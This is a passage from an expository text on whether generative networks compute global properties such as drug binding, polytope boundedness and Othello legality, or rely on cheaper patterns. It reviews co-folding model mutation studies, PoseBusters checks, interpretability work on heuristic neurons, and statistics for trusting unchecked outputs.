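Attention makes global consistency possible but doesn't guarantee it. Han and colleagues found shadows pointing the wrong way and mirrors with impossible reflections in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev, both current in early 2025. These were selected examples, so they show that such errors occurred but not how often, and newer image models may make fewer of them.

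## Drug molecules placed in proteins

Testing whether a drug molecule would physically bind where a network places it in a protein takes a laboratory experiment or a long simulation, whereas the length of a drawn shadow can be checked with a ruler. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered protein sequences so that the proteins' usual partner molecules should no longer bind. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still often put the molecules in the same place.

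### What co-folding models generate

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, or residues. Each residue has a side chain, which may be large or small, charged or greasy. Many drugs are small molecules that bind in a pocket of a protein and change what the protein does. Chemists call the molecule a ligand, and its position and shape in the pocket a pose.

AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 are co-folding models. They take a protein's sequence and a ligand's chemical structure and generate coordinates for the atoms of both. Most also take an alignment of related protein sequences as input. All four learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Like many image generators, most are diffusion models, but they start from random atom positions instead of random pixels.

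Researchers usually score a pose by its RMSD, the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and measured positions of the ligand's atoms. A pose counts as correct if the RMSD is below 2 Å, a little more than the length of a typical carbon–carbon bond. According to Masters and colleagues, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of the ligands in a standard test set correctly, compared with 38% for DiffDock, the best earlier network.

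Software can quickly check several conditions that a correct pose should meet. The bonds should have normal lengths, aromatic rings should be flat, and atoms should not overlap. The molecule should also have the right handedness, because its mirror image may be a different substance.

Drug designers also want to know whether the molecule binds there. Binding depends on the attractions and repulsions among all the atoms, including those in the surrounding water. It also depends on the alternatives, since a molecule leaves the pocket if it is more stable elsewhere. A single set of coordinates does not show these alternatives.

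### The PoseBusters checklist

*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) presents a program that checks the conditions that are easy to compute. The program first checks that the output has the same formula, bonds and handedness as the real ligand. It then checks the ligand's shape. Bond lengths and angles must be within 25% of accepted limits, aromatic rings must be flat to within 0.25 Å, and the ligand's own atoms must not collide. The ligand's energy may be at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule.

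The last group of checks concerns the ligand's surroundings. No atom of the ligand may come too close to the protein or to other bound molecules, and less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume may overlap with the protein. Buttenschoen and colleagues chose tolerances that nearly all the experimental structures in their test sets met.

They applied the checks to five neural networks and two conventional docking programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina. The table shows results for 85 well-known complexes, most of which the networks had seen in training.

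| Method | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and passing every check |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock fell from first place to third. TankBind often got the molecule's handedness wrong, and Uni-Mol its bond lengths. The docking programs' scores fell only slightly because these programs restrict how a ligand can change shape and penalise overlaps with the protein, so they meet most of the conditions by design. On 308 newer complexes that none of the networks had trained on, DiffDock produced correct and valid poses for 12%, compared with 55% for Gold and 58% for Vina.

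Many of the networks' poses passed after Buttenschoen and colleagues adjusted the ligand's atoms with a force field, a set of formulas for the energy of an arrangement of atoms. They conclude that the networks lacked some of the physics in force fields.

The checklist does not test for binding. Its distance checks only set minimum distances, so an intact molecule far from the protein would pass them all.

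### Mutating the binding site

Masters and colleagues began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They selected the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of the ATP and replaced them in three ways.

The "removal" test changed all 11 residues to glycine, which has almost no side chain, so most of the contacts that held the ATP disappeared. The "packing" test changed all 11 to phenylalanine, whose bulky, greasy side chains should fill the pocket. The "inversion" test replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. For example, two positively charged lysines, which attract ATP's negative phosphates, became glycine, and six other residues became tryptophan, the largest amino acid.

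With the original sequence, AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP 0.2 Å from its measured position, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, the least accurate of the four models, placed it 2.2 Å away. After removal, all four kept the same general pose. After packing, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still placed the ATP entirely inside the pocket, while the other two shifted it but tended to place it in the same area. After inversion, the models again placed the ATP in the original pocket. Several of the packing and inversion predictions had overlapping atoms.

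The training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the tests on a complex it did not include, the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 placed the inhibitor almost correctly in the original protein and hardly moved it after any of the three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced it even in the original protein.

Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly kept their pose after each type of mutation. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% matched the measured pose for the original proteins, and between 42% and 52% still matched it after the mutations. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to the mutations, but often not enough to move the ligand.

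Accuracy on natural complexes does not show whether a model computes the interaction or recognises the pocket, because a familiar pocket normally comes with the contacts that hold its ligand. The mutations remove those contacts but leave most of the sequence unchanged. A model that computes the interaction should move the ligand, while one that recognises the protein could leave it in place. The sequence alignment makes recognition more likely, because a search for relatives of the mutated protein will probably find the same ones as before.

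To check whether the ligands should leave, the researchers simulated the atoms' motion with a method that pushes the ligand in and out of the pocket and estimates how much time it would spend in each state. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the original CDK2, 42% after removal, and 0% after packing or inversion. Leaving ATP in the glycine pocket is therefore not clearly a mistake, and the packing and inversion tests are much stronger evidence against the models.

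The researchers also changed the ligands, replacing ATP's negatively charged phosphates with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. In the simulations, none of these molecules stayed bound in the original pose. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still placed them in almost that pose, while AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly displaced the one with three positive groups.

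In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first methyl group, which they counted as the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and binding collapsed only with the second, so Chai-1 responded to the change too early.

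### Whether the test was fair

One reviewer pointed out in the paper's published *Peer Review File* that developers designed these models for pairs known to bind, so their failure to recognise pairs that do not bind is unsurprising. The models are trained on structures with ligands in place, just as Nødland's networks were trained only on valid polytopes. A model that must return a pose may reasonably fall back on the usual pocket. This explains why the models never reject a ligand, but it does not justify poses with overlapping atoms.

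Another reviewer noted that in the case studies, confidence in the ligand's position fell from above 90 for the original complexes to below 90 after the changes, which a user could take as a warning. Masters and colleagues replied that a threshold of 90 would reject almost everything, because fewer than 5% of the 285 unmodified complexes reached it, although about 80% of the predictions were correct. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) also casts doubt on confidence as a warning. On average, up to 40% of a protein's residues could change before AlphaFold 3 predicted a meaningfully different fold, and its confidence scores were similarly insensitive to the changes.

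This result also weakens one of the paper's controls. AlphaFold 3 predicted that 95% of the mutated proteins would keep their shape without the ligand, but it might have predicted this even for proteins that would no longer fold.

Masters and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the mutated proteins and measured whether they bind. Their evidence that binding fails comes from simulations of a few systems, not of all 285 complexes. They also tried two physical methods that need less computation, and both gave misleading answers. A quick energy estimate showed ATP binding more strongly to the packed pocket than to the original one (−236 against −194 kJ/mol), and a docking program placed ATP within 2.3 Å of its usual pose in the packed pocket. A pose can therefore pass geometric checks and a rough calculation of forces even when a full simulation rules it out.

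Evidence from real complexes avoids some of these objections, because the molecules are known to bind and the correct position comes from an experiment. The measured structure of the inhibitor zovegalisib bound to a mutant form of the protein PI3Kα shows the drug in a pocket separate from the one for ATP. In *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* (2026), every co-folding model tested put it in the ATP pocket, about 16 Å away, although most predictions had the protein's overall fold right. *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking* (2026) found a similar weakness across a set of related proteins, where AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, were less accurate for ligands that bind outside the usual site.

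### Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes

If the models rely on familiarity, they should do worse on complexes that are unlike their training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested this with 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff. They scored each complex by its similarity to the closest training complex. The score combines how much of the pocket the two share and how closely their ligands overlap in shape and chemical features.

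Success rose with similarity for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. It was only about 20% for the most novel poses, according to IPT's *Co-Folding Models*. Many of the successes at low similarity involved common molecules, such as cofactors and related compounds, which appeared in many other proteins in the training data.

The unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional docking program the protein's true shape and the pocket's location, it did about equally well at every level of similarity. They also copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex and adjusted it slightly. On familiar complexes this came close to AlphaFold 3, especially when only the ligand's RMSD counted. The copying method had an unfair advantage, because they used the true answer to find the best complex to copy. Still, it reached this accuracy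 without computing any interaction from scratch.

The models usually found the right pocket even for unfamiliar complexes, and failed mainly at placing a new ligand within it. The MEK1 test needs qualifying too, because the training data probably included a similar pocket, even though the complex itself was new. Its similarity score was 46 out of 100, and even complexes scoring 30 to 40 shared, on average, over 80% of the pocket with their closest training example.

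Passing the PoseBusters checks did not depend on familiarity. Among accurate predictions, 67% passed every check when similarity was below 50 and 72% when it was above, a difference within the margin of error. The most common failure was an atom too close to the protein, in 23% of predictions, followed by wrong handedness, in 16%.

Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that steers the atoms towards valid geometry as it generates them, eliminated most of these failures. But it was no more accurate than Boltz-1, and its accuracy fell in the same way on unfamiliar complexes. Many of its poses for the least familiar complexes must therefore pass the checklist and still be wrong. In the University of Basel statement *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, Lill recommends building physical and chemical laws into future models, but the Boltz-1x result suggests that rules about valid geometry would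 not be enough.

AlphaFold 3's 81% on the PoseBusters test set is weak evidence that it can handle new cases, because 87% of the complexes in that set have a similarity above 50 to the training data. Boltz-2 trained on more than 25,000 additional structures, which made more of the test complexes familiar but did not noticeably improve its results on unfamiliar ones.

### Boltz-2 and binding strength

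Boltz-2 also predicts whether a ligand binds and how strongly. Its developers trained this part on laboratory measurements, so the objection that the model was not trained to predict binding does not apply.

*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that Boltz-2 ranked a randomly chosen binder above a non-binder about 75% of the time on one dataset, compared with 58% to 65% for docking methods. But Bret and colleagues found that mutating key residues in the binding site did not change Boltz-2's classifications, and sometimes even replacing the protein with a different one did not.

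*Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* (Suenaga and Okimoto, 2026) tested Boltz-2 on mutations found in cancer patients, many of which make tumours resistant to drugs. The predicted changes in drug strength correlated well with the measured ones (r = 0.72). The T315I mutation, for example, makes the drug dasatinib about 2,100 times weaker but ponatinib only 5 times weaker. Boltz-2 predicted factors of about 63 and 3, which are too small but in the right order, whereas a model that only recognised the protein would have predicted no change.

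However, these mutations are well studied, and many measurements of these drugs were in public databases that Boltz-2's developers used for training. Suenaga and Okimoto cannot rule out that the training data included some of the results the model was tested on. In *BoltzOmics* (2026), which covers four other proteins, Boltz-2's average correlation with experiment was about 0.75 for the normal proteins and 0.48 to 0.60 for mutants. Boltz-2 still did better on the mutants than the docking methods, which reached about 0.40 at most.

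Findings also differ on whether Boltz-2 favours ligands that resemble known compounds. Bret and colleagues found no obvious bias of this kind, but *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* (2026) found that Boltz-2's success at identifying binders rose strongly with their similarity to compounds in ChEMBL, one of its training databases.

### Rare poses and learned physics

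A generator's less likely outputs can also show what it has learned. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) repeatedly altered part of the random noise from which Boltz-2 generates a structure, favouring changes that led to unusual structures. He then corrected for this preference to estimate the probability of poses that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

For the MEK1 complex that Masters and colleagues had used, which was by then in Boltz-2's training data, the model gave the correct pose a probability of 92%. In nearly all the remaining cases, one end of the inhibitor was rotated. A force-field calculation showed no stable state for this rotated pose, and Hasyim concludes that it is probably an artifact of the model. The rotation puts a polar group where two thirds of the known MEK1 structures with nucleotides, such as ATP, have a similar group. The model may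 have learned the position from these other ligands.

The antibiotic aurodox was harder. Boltz-2's most likely pose (54% probability) was 22 Å from the measured site, and the correct pose had a probability of 23%. Aurodox has 11 atoms whose arrangement can be left- or right-handed, and a typical output had the wrong handedness at five of them. Hasyim ran Boltz-2 without its optional steering, so by default the model did not meet even the simple condition of correct handedness.

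Other results suggest that the model does more than recall training examples. A compound called 4-FPP can bind in two pockets of the protein p38α. The model placed 4-FPP alone in the ATP pocket in 99.97% of cases, but when another drug occupied that pocket, it placed 4-FPP in the second pocket in 99.99% of cases. This is physically sensible, although the training data contain examples of both arrangements.

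The training data contain a closed and an open form of the bacterial protein EF-Tu. Boltz-2 also generated a half-open form that has no match in the data, with a probability of 0.018%. With one force field, this form had a local energy minimum, as a real intermediate should, but with a second the energy kept rising.

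## Tests that tell a shortcut from a computed property

In each case so far, valid objects also share a pattern that is easier to compute than the property itself, and a network could produce plausible objects by matching that pattern alone. The table lists each case with the evidence that best distinguished matching the pattern from computing the property.

| Case | Property | Cheaper pattern | Most informative evidence |
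|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes | Bounded region | Both signs in every column | Which properties failed in the same output |
| Triangulations | One set of heights for all simplices | Matching neighbours | Classifying irregular triangulations |
| Eigenvectors | Vectors that reconstruct the matrix | Right eigenvalues and lengths | What wrong outputs still got right |
| Taxi routes | One consistent map | Legal next turns | Forced detours and edited activations |
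| Tile maps | Agreement along a whole row | Permitted windows | Adding an input shared by the row |
| Drawn shadows | Exact length | Correct side of the pole | Measuring the shadows |
| Drug molecules | Binding in the pocket | Familiar pocket | Mutating the pocket |

The methods behind this evidence, together with two that the cases hardly used, amount to six tests. Each of them can mislead.

### Baselines that see only local context

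The easiest test compares the network with a generator that uses only a few neighbouring tokens. If this baseline produces valid objects about as often as the network does, the network's validity rate is no evidence that it uses anything global. If the network does much better, as Nødland's transformer does, this shows only that it uses more distant information, which may still be an easily computed pattern such as column signs.

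A stricter baseline would also reproduce the suspected pattern. For polytopes, a program could sample from the ten-token baseline and keep only the matrices with both a positive and a negative entry in every column. If most of those matrices still defined unbounded regions, local frequencies and column signs together could not explain the transformer's 909 bounded outputs.

Some baselines are too weak to be informative. In the board game Othello, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that an untrained network chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time, compared with 0.01% after training on random legal games. A legal move is always next to an occupied square, so a program that picked any empty square beside a disc would be a stronger baseline,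 even though it ignores the rest of the rule.

### Conditions that survive a failure

Another test is to check every condition separately on each failed output. If the failures meet the conditions that are easy to compute and violate only the hard one, the network probably handles the easy ones separately. If all the conditions fail at once, a single cause is more likely, such as a route generator tracking its position incorrectly. But random slips and numerical errors can also produce the first pattern, as they may have done for polytopes and eigenvectors.

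In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found a cleaner example by training language models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 reshufflings. Each reshuffling has a parity, odd or even, set by the number of swaps it takes. Going from ABC to BAC takes one swap, so it is odd, and going to BCA takes two, so it is even. The parity of the final order depends only on how many of the reshufflings were odd. A correct answer must have the right parity, but half of all possible orders also have it.

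Some models learned to get the parity right over the full length of the training sequences before they learned the order, and they lost the order before the parity as the test sequences grew longer. In other models, parity and order improved together and failed at the same length. Sometimes a model of the first kind differed from one of the second only in the order in which it had seen the training examples.

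Parity survived, which is good evidence that the first group of models computed it separately. These models also tracked the exact order almost perfectly up to about the training length, so they did not rely on parity alone.

### Comparing near misses with valid objects

This test compares the probabilities a sequence model gives to a valid object and to an invalid one that keeps the suspected pattern. The two objects must otherwise match closely. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Probabilities were informative within pairs of nearly identical sentences, but they separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences came from different pairs. A grammatical sentence may be improbable because it says something unusual. Similarly, a valid polytope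 with a rare entry such as −4 may be less probable than an invalid one made of common rows.

The experiment would be simple for the compactness of Nødland's polytopes. It would start with polytopes from the half of the list that a network did not train on, which limits the effect of memorisation. Each polytope would get three altered versions, each with one changed entry:

- a version that loses a column's only positive or only negative entry, which makes the region unbounded;
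- a near miss, which keeps both signs in every column but is also unbounded;
- a control, which keeps both signs and stays bounded but is no longer smooth.

The seven-dimensional polytope from the discussion of column signs provides a matched near miss and control. Two of its rows are (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1). Changing the first entry of the second of these to −1 gives the near miss, because the region becomes unbounded along (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Making the same change to the other row gives the control, because the region remains bounded but is not smooth.

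No rule about single rows can identify the near miss, because its altered row, (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1), also appears in a different polytope that has all five properties. That polytope results when the row replaces (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) instead.

The score for each alteration is the drop in log-probability per token:

s = (log P(original) − log P(altered)) / n

where n is the number of tokens. An altered matrix has as many tokens as its original, so dividing by n does not affect which of them the network favours. It puts polytopes with different numbers of rows on a common scale. If an alteration adds or removes a row, each log-probability needs dividing by its own length, because every extra token lowers a string's probability.

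The three explanations predict different scores:

| Explanation | Sign lost, unbounded | Near miss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column-sign shortcut | Large | Small | Small |
| Computed boundedness | Large | Large | Small |
| Correct structure with random slips | Medium | Medium | Medium |

If a network's errors are random, the error rate determines the score. Suppose the network writes the wrong entry 1% of the time, split equally between two wrong values, and then continues as if it had written the right one. Each alteration lowers the log-probability by log(0.99/0.005), or about 5.3. Dividing this by the seven-dimensional matrix's 73 tokens, including line breaks and the end marker, gives a score of about 0.07.

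Equal scores would also fit a network that tested for both smoothness and boundedness, since it would penalise all three alterations. The probability of the end marker could help distinguish this kind of testing from random errors. A network that tests the whole matrix should give the end marker a lower probability after an altered matrix than after the original, because the object is not yet valid. If the network just makes a random error and continues, the two probabilities should be the same.

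A high probability for near misses would not prove that the network lacks the property. The altered row may be common in the training data, which would raise its probability even if the network computes the property. The network may also represent the property internally without using it reliably. The taxi model, for example, had an accurate map but sometimes tracked its position on it incorrectly. A low probability can mislead too, since a network may assign a low probability to a second −1 in a row merely because it is rare, so the test needs controls with equally rare rows.

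Even a network that favours the valid object in every pair can produce many invalid ones. Suppose the eight-dimensional matrix from the polytope experiment is 200 times as probable as each of its 155 one-entry alterations. Together, the alterations would be 78% as probable as the original. About 44% of outputs from this group would then be alterations, and most of those would be invalid.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a related bound by turning a generator into a classifier that accepts any output whose probability is above a threshold. Apart from some correction terms, the generator's error rate is at least twice the classifier's. Poor separation therefore implies frequent errors, but the example shows that a generator with good separation within pairs can still make frequent errors.

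### Data in which pattern and property come apart

If a pattern is common but not necessary, researchers can train a network on valid objects that lack it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how people collected the data. The algorithm that wrote the polytope lists probably introduced some correlations of the second kind through its conventions. Random changes of coordinates would remove these conventions without changing the polytopes. If a network trained on the rewritten lists still produced valid polytopes, it would not need the conventions.

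Column signs are different, because every bounded polytope has them in any coordinates. Only invalid examples can separate a necessary condition from the property.

Withholding part of the training data is a weaker version of this test. *Emergent World Representations* removed every game that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%. It could not have recalled those games, but the same arrangements of discs also occur after other openings, so local rules learned from the remaining games would have worked as well.

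Changing the training data can also change the mechanism a network learns. When Li and colleagues first trained models to predict only the parity, the models went on to use the mechanism that computes parity separately. Models first trained to predict the next item in sequences with an artificial topic structure always learned the other mechanism. Retraining therefore shows what a network of a given design can learn, but not necessarily what the original network learned.

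### Training on invalid examples

Invalid examples can also improve a generator. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues, 2023) tested this on pictures of load-bearing structures, in which all the material must be connected. It used generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a second network trained to distinguish its outputs from real examples. A generator trained only on connected structures produced disconnected ones 32.8% of the time.

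The researchers then added one of two kinds of invalid example. The first were mostly structures with small floating patches added artificially. The second were disconnected structures that a simple program found in the output of a generator trained only on valid examples. The table shows averages over six training runs.

| Invalid examples | Disconnected outputs, earlier method | Disconnected outputs, new method |
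|---|---|---|
| Artificial patches | 28.2% | 17.6% |
| A generator's own failures | 15.5% | 14.8% |

The generator's own failures were more useful as invalid training examples than artificial patches, probably because they were closer to valid structures. For the new method, the share of disconnected outputs differed by no more than the variation between runs, but the amount of disconnected material changed more clearly. Disconnected material averaged 0.20% of the image without invalid examples, 0.28% with artificial patches and 0.11% with the generator's own failures. Training on artificial patches may have taught the network to avoid small floating pieces but not disconnection in general.

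Adding a few invalid examples to the training data can reduce invalid outputs more than adding many valid ones. In a two-dimensional test problem, a generator trained on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points produced 2.0% invalid outputs, compared with 11.9% for one trained on 16,000 valid points alone. But on ship hulls, over 90% of the outputs were invalid with or without invalid examples. The earlier method also sometimes produced only a few designs, which reduced coverage.

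If training on hard near misses greatly improves a generator, it had probably learned only an incomplete pattern from the valid examples. The improvement does not show that the retrained network computes the property, since it may just have learned another pattern that excludes those near misses. The invalid polytopes that Nødland's checks identified and the failed triangulations that Arnal and colleagues discarded could serve as hard near misses.

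### Changing the input or the partial output

The tests with forced detours on taxi routes and mutated binding sites changed something that a network had to take into account, then measured whether its output changed correctly. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) studied a simple version with artificial languages. They gave a network a prompt that broke one of the language's rules and tested whether the network still followed the others.

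*Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) gives the example of a language of strings such as aabb, defined by two rules. The numbers of a's and b's must match, and no a may follow a b. The prompt abaa already breaks the rule about order, but a network can still match the numbers by adding two b's.

No training string begins with abaa, so the training data do not determine how the network should continue it, and two networks that fit the data equally well can continue it differently. A network that fails to match the numbers here may still count correctly on ordinary strings.

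Interventions that leave a valid continuation, like the taxi detours, are easier to interpret, but a network can still respond correctly by using a shortcut. In the earlier polytope example, where the last row needs a 2 to close an escape direction, a network could choose the 2 just because it makes the entries in that column add up to zero.

Researchers also need to know the right response, which was unclear for ATP in the pocket without side chains.

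### Collections of simple rules inside networks

The most direct test is to examine how a network produces its answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of individual components with those from a different prompt, then measured how much this changed the answer.

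In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple numerical patterns. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made the model more likely to output numbers in that range. Others responded to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands.

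The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and the effect on other prompts was usually smaller. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, they chose which neurons to switch off for each prompt according to the patterns it fitted. Switching off 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every training stage they tested.

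Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Prompts that the model got wrong matched slightly more of the relevant neurons on average, so a lack of such neurons did not cause the errors. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The researchers defined the patterns after inspecting the neurons, so their categories could hide a more systematic organisation. All four models represented multi-digit numbers as single tokens, and models that process digits separately may work differently.

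In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita found that three Llama 3 models used a shared set of heuristic neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of addition and subtraction failures. The same neurons can therefore produce the right answer in both formats. But this doesn't explain why they failed the first time, because the copied activations already contained information about the answer.

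Finding heuristics does not rule out a more exact method elsewhere in the network. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) states that its methods cannot exclude exact computation, and that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) describes a similar collection of rules in the Othello network. If a player has just moved at A4 and the next two squares in that line, B4 and C4, are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

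Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the network's eight layers detected 75% of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5% in most of the relevant layers.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for neurons that follow rules about the board. Short decision trees based on the board accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The researchers then switched off all the neurons they had linked to a particular arrangement of pieces that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with only 0.8% when a different arrangement made the same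 move legal. The neurons therefore had the predicted role, but most moves kept at least 1% of their original probability without them, so the network must have other mechanisms too.

A readout of a network's activations gives weaker evidence of what the network uses than switching neurons off does. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear readouts could separate legal from illegal Othello moves and distinguish three kinds of violation. They also measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. This measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, and about 75% after they converted the activations into a sparser form. These results show that the activations contain information about legality, but not that the network uses it to choose its moves.

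Inspection sometimes finds more than simple rules. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represented future moves internally, and that these representations were crucial to its output in some positions.

### When enough patterns become the property

A collection of simple rules can amount to an exact method. An Othello move is legal exactly when the board contains at least one of the 15 to 18 arrangements that allow a move on that square. A network that tracked the board correctly and detected every such arrangement would apply the whole rule, even if each neuron checked only a small part of it. A reader who commented on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* similarly noted that a standard parallel circuit for adding numbers looks like a mass of simple operations when examined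 piece by piece.

The patterns can also combine when an output must satisfy all of them. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 and a last digit of 8 leave 158, 168 and 178. Also requiring a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 leaves only 158. In the string language, a string is valid exactly when the numbers of a's and b's match and all the a's come before the b's.

Some of the models that Li and colleagues trained combined parity with other information to identify the order of three objects. Three objects have six possible orders, and parity narrows these to three. The activations also divided the six orders into three pairs, each with one odd and one even order, so the pair and the parity together identified the exact order. But these models generally handled long sequences less well than models that did not compute parity separately. A combination of patterns can therefore be enough to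 determine the answer in principle but still be hard to compute reliably.

If a set of patterns is sufficient for the property on every input in some range, that range contains no near misses, and a network that checks all the patterns accurately has computed the property there. The patterns may not be sufficient for larger objects. For example, a list of directions that decides whether small polytopes are bounded may be too short in a higher dimension or with larger entries. The same commenter suggested that a collection of rules should count as one algorithm if a short description generates the rules for every size.

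A set of patterns may instead be sufficient only for typical inputs. A generator that ignored regularity would rarely make a mistake on polygons whose fine triangulations are nearly all regular, but it would often fail on a collection chosen to contain many irregular ones. Random test objects would seldom reveal the difference, since for the 4 × 4 square a tester would have to draw about 500 fine triangulations on average to find an irregular one. Deliberately constructing near misses is much more efficient.

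## How far generated objects can be trusted without a check

An output drawn at random from Nødland's eight-dimensional transformer has a 40% chance of being fully valid. A user who needs better odds can check every output, check a few, or test only the conditions that take little computation.

### What a partial filter removes

Suppose the user can test only for compactness. Every valid polytope passes, so the test rejects only invalid outputs, and the valid share rises from v to v/f, where f is the share of all outputs that pass. For the transformer, 909 outputs pass, of which 404 (44%) are valid. Testing for whole-number corners as well leaves 755 outputs, of which 54% are valid, so nearly half of the outputs that pass both tests are still invalid.

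The gain is small because the network already meets these conditions most of the time. Testing for compactness removes only 91 of the 596 invalid outputs, and a test for column signs can remove no more than those 91, since every bounded region has both signs in every column. The same tests are much more useful with the ten-token baseline, where compactness raises the valid share from 0.2% to about 10% (2 out of 21) and the two tests together leave only the two valid polytopes. A filter helps most when it tests something the generator has not learned, and it removes nothing when it tests for a shortcut that the generator relies on and always gets right.

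Fully checking 1,000 outputs took about six hours, and only 404 passed, so each confirmed polytope required about 54 seconds of computing. The figure is 91 seconds for the one-layer LSTM and three hours for the baseline.

Testing for compactness first would save at most 9% of this time. Testing for whole-number corners first would also save little, because it requires listing the corners, which is most of the work of testing for smoothness. But the full check could skip normality, which follows from the other properties in eight dimensions, and would then take less than 54 seconds.

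### Spot checks

Someone with a million outputs may prefer to check a random sample. If a share p of the outputs is invalid, n random outputs are all valid with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A sample with no failures therefore puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 300 valid outputs out of 300 suggest a failure rate below 1%, which still allows for up to 10,000 invalid outputs in the million.

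A failure rate estimated from a sample applies only to outputs generated in the same way as that sample. A different sampling temperature, a longer object or a new kind of input can change the rate. For example, a spot check of AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes would not have revealed its much lower accuracy on novel ones.

### Picking out the most surprising output

Choosing which outputs to use also changes the odds that they are correct. A counterexample to Oda's conjecture would be a polytope that is smooth but not normal. Suppose a generator much better than Nødland's produces smooth polytopes 99% of the time, and a researcher saves effort by testing its outputs only for normality. An output that fails the test would look like a counterexample, although nobody has checked that it is smooth.

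Let v be the share of outputs that are smooth, s the share of smooth outputs that are not normal, and t the share of the other outputs that are not normal. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the candidate is smooth is

vs / (vs + (1 − v)t)

Nødland's counts give a rough value for t. When his transformer wrote lists of corners, 714 of its 1,000 outputs were not smooth, and 590 of those (83%) were not normal. The value of s is unknown, but suppose the conjecture is false and one smooth output in a million is a counterexample. If 99% of a generator's outputs are smooth (v = 0.99), the formula gives a 0.012% chance, or about 1 in 8,400, that an apparent counterexample is real. An apparent counterexample is therefore almost certainly not smooth, even though nearly all of the generator's outputs are. If the conjecture is true, s is zero and every apparent counterexample is an error.

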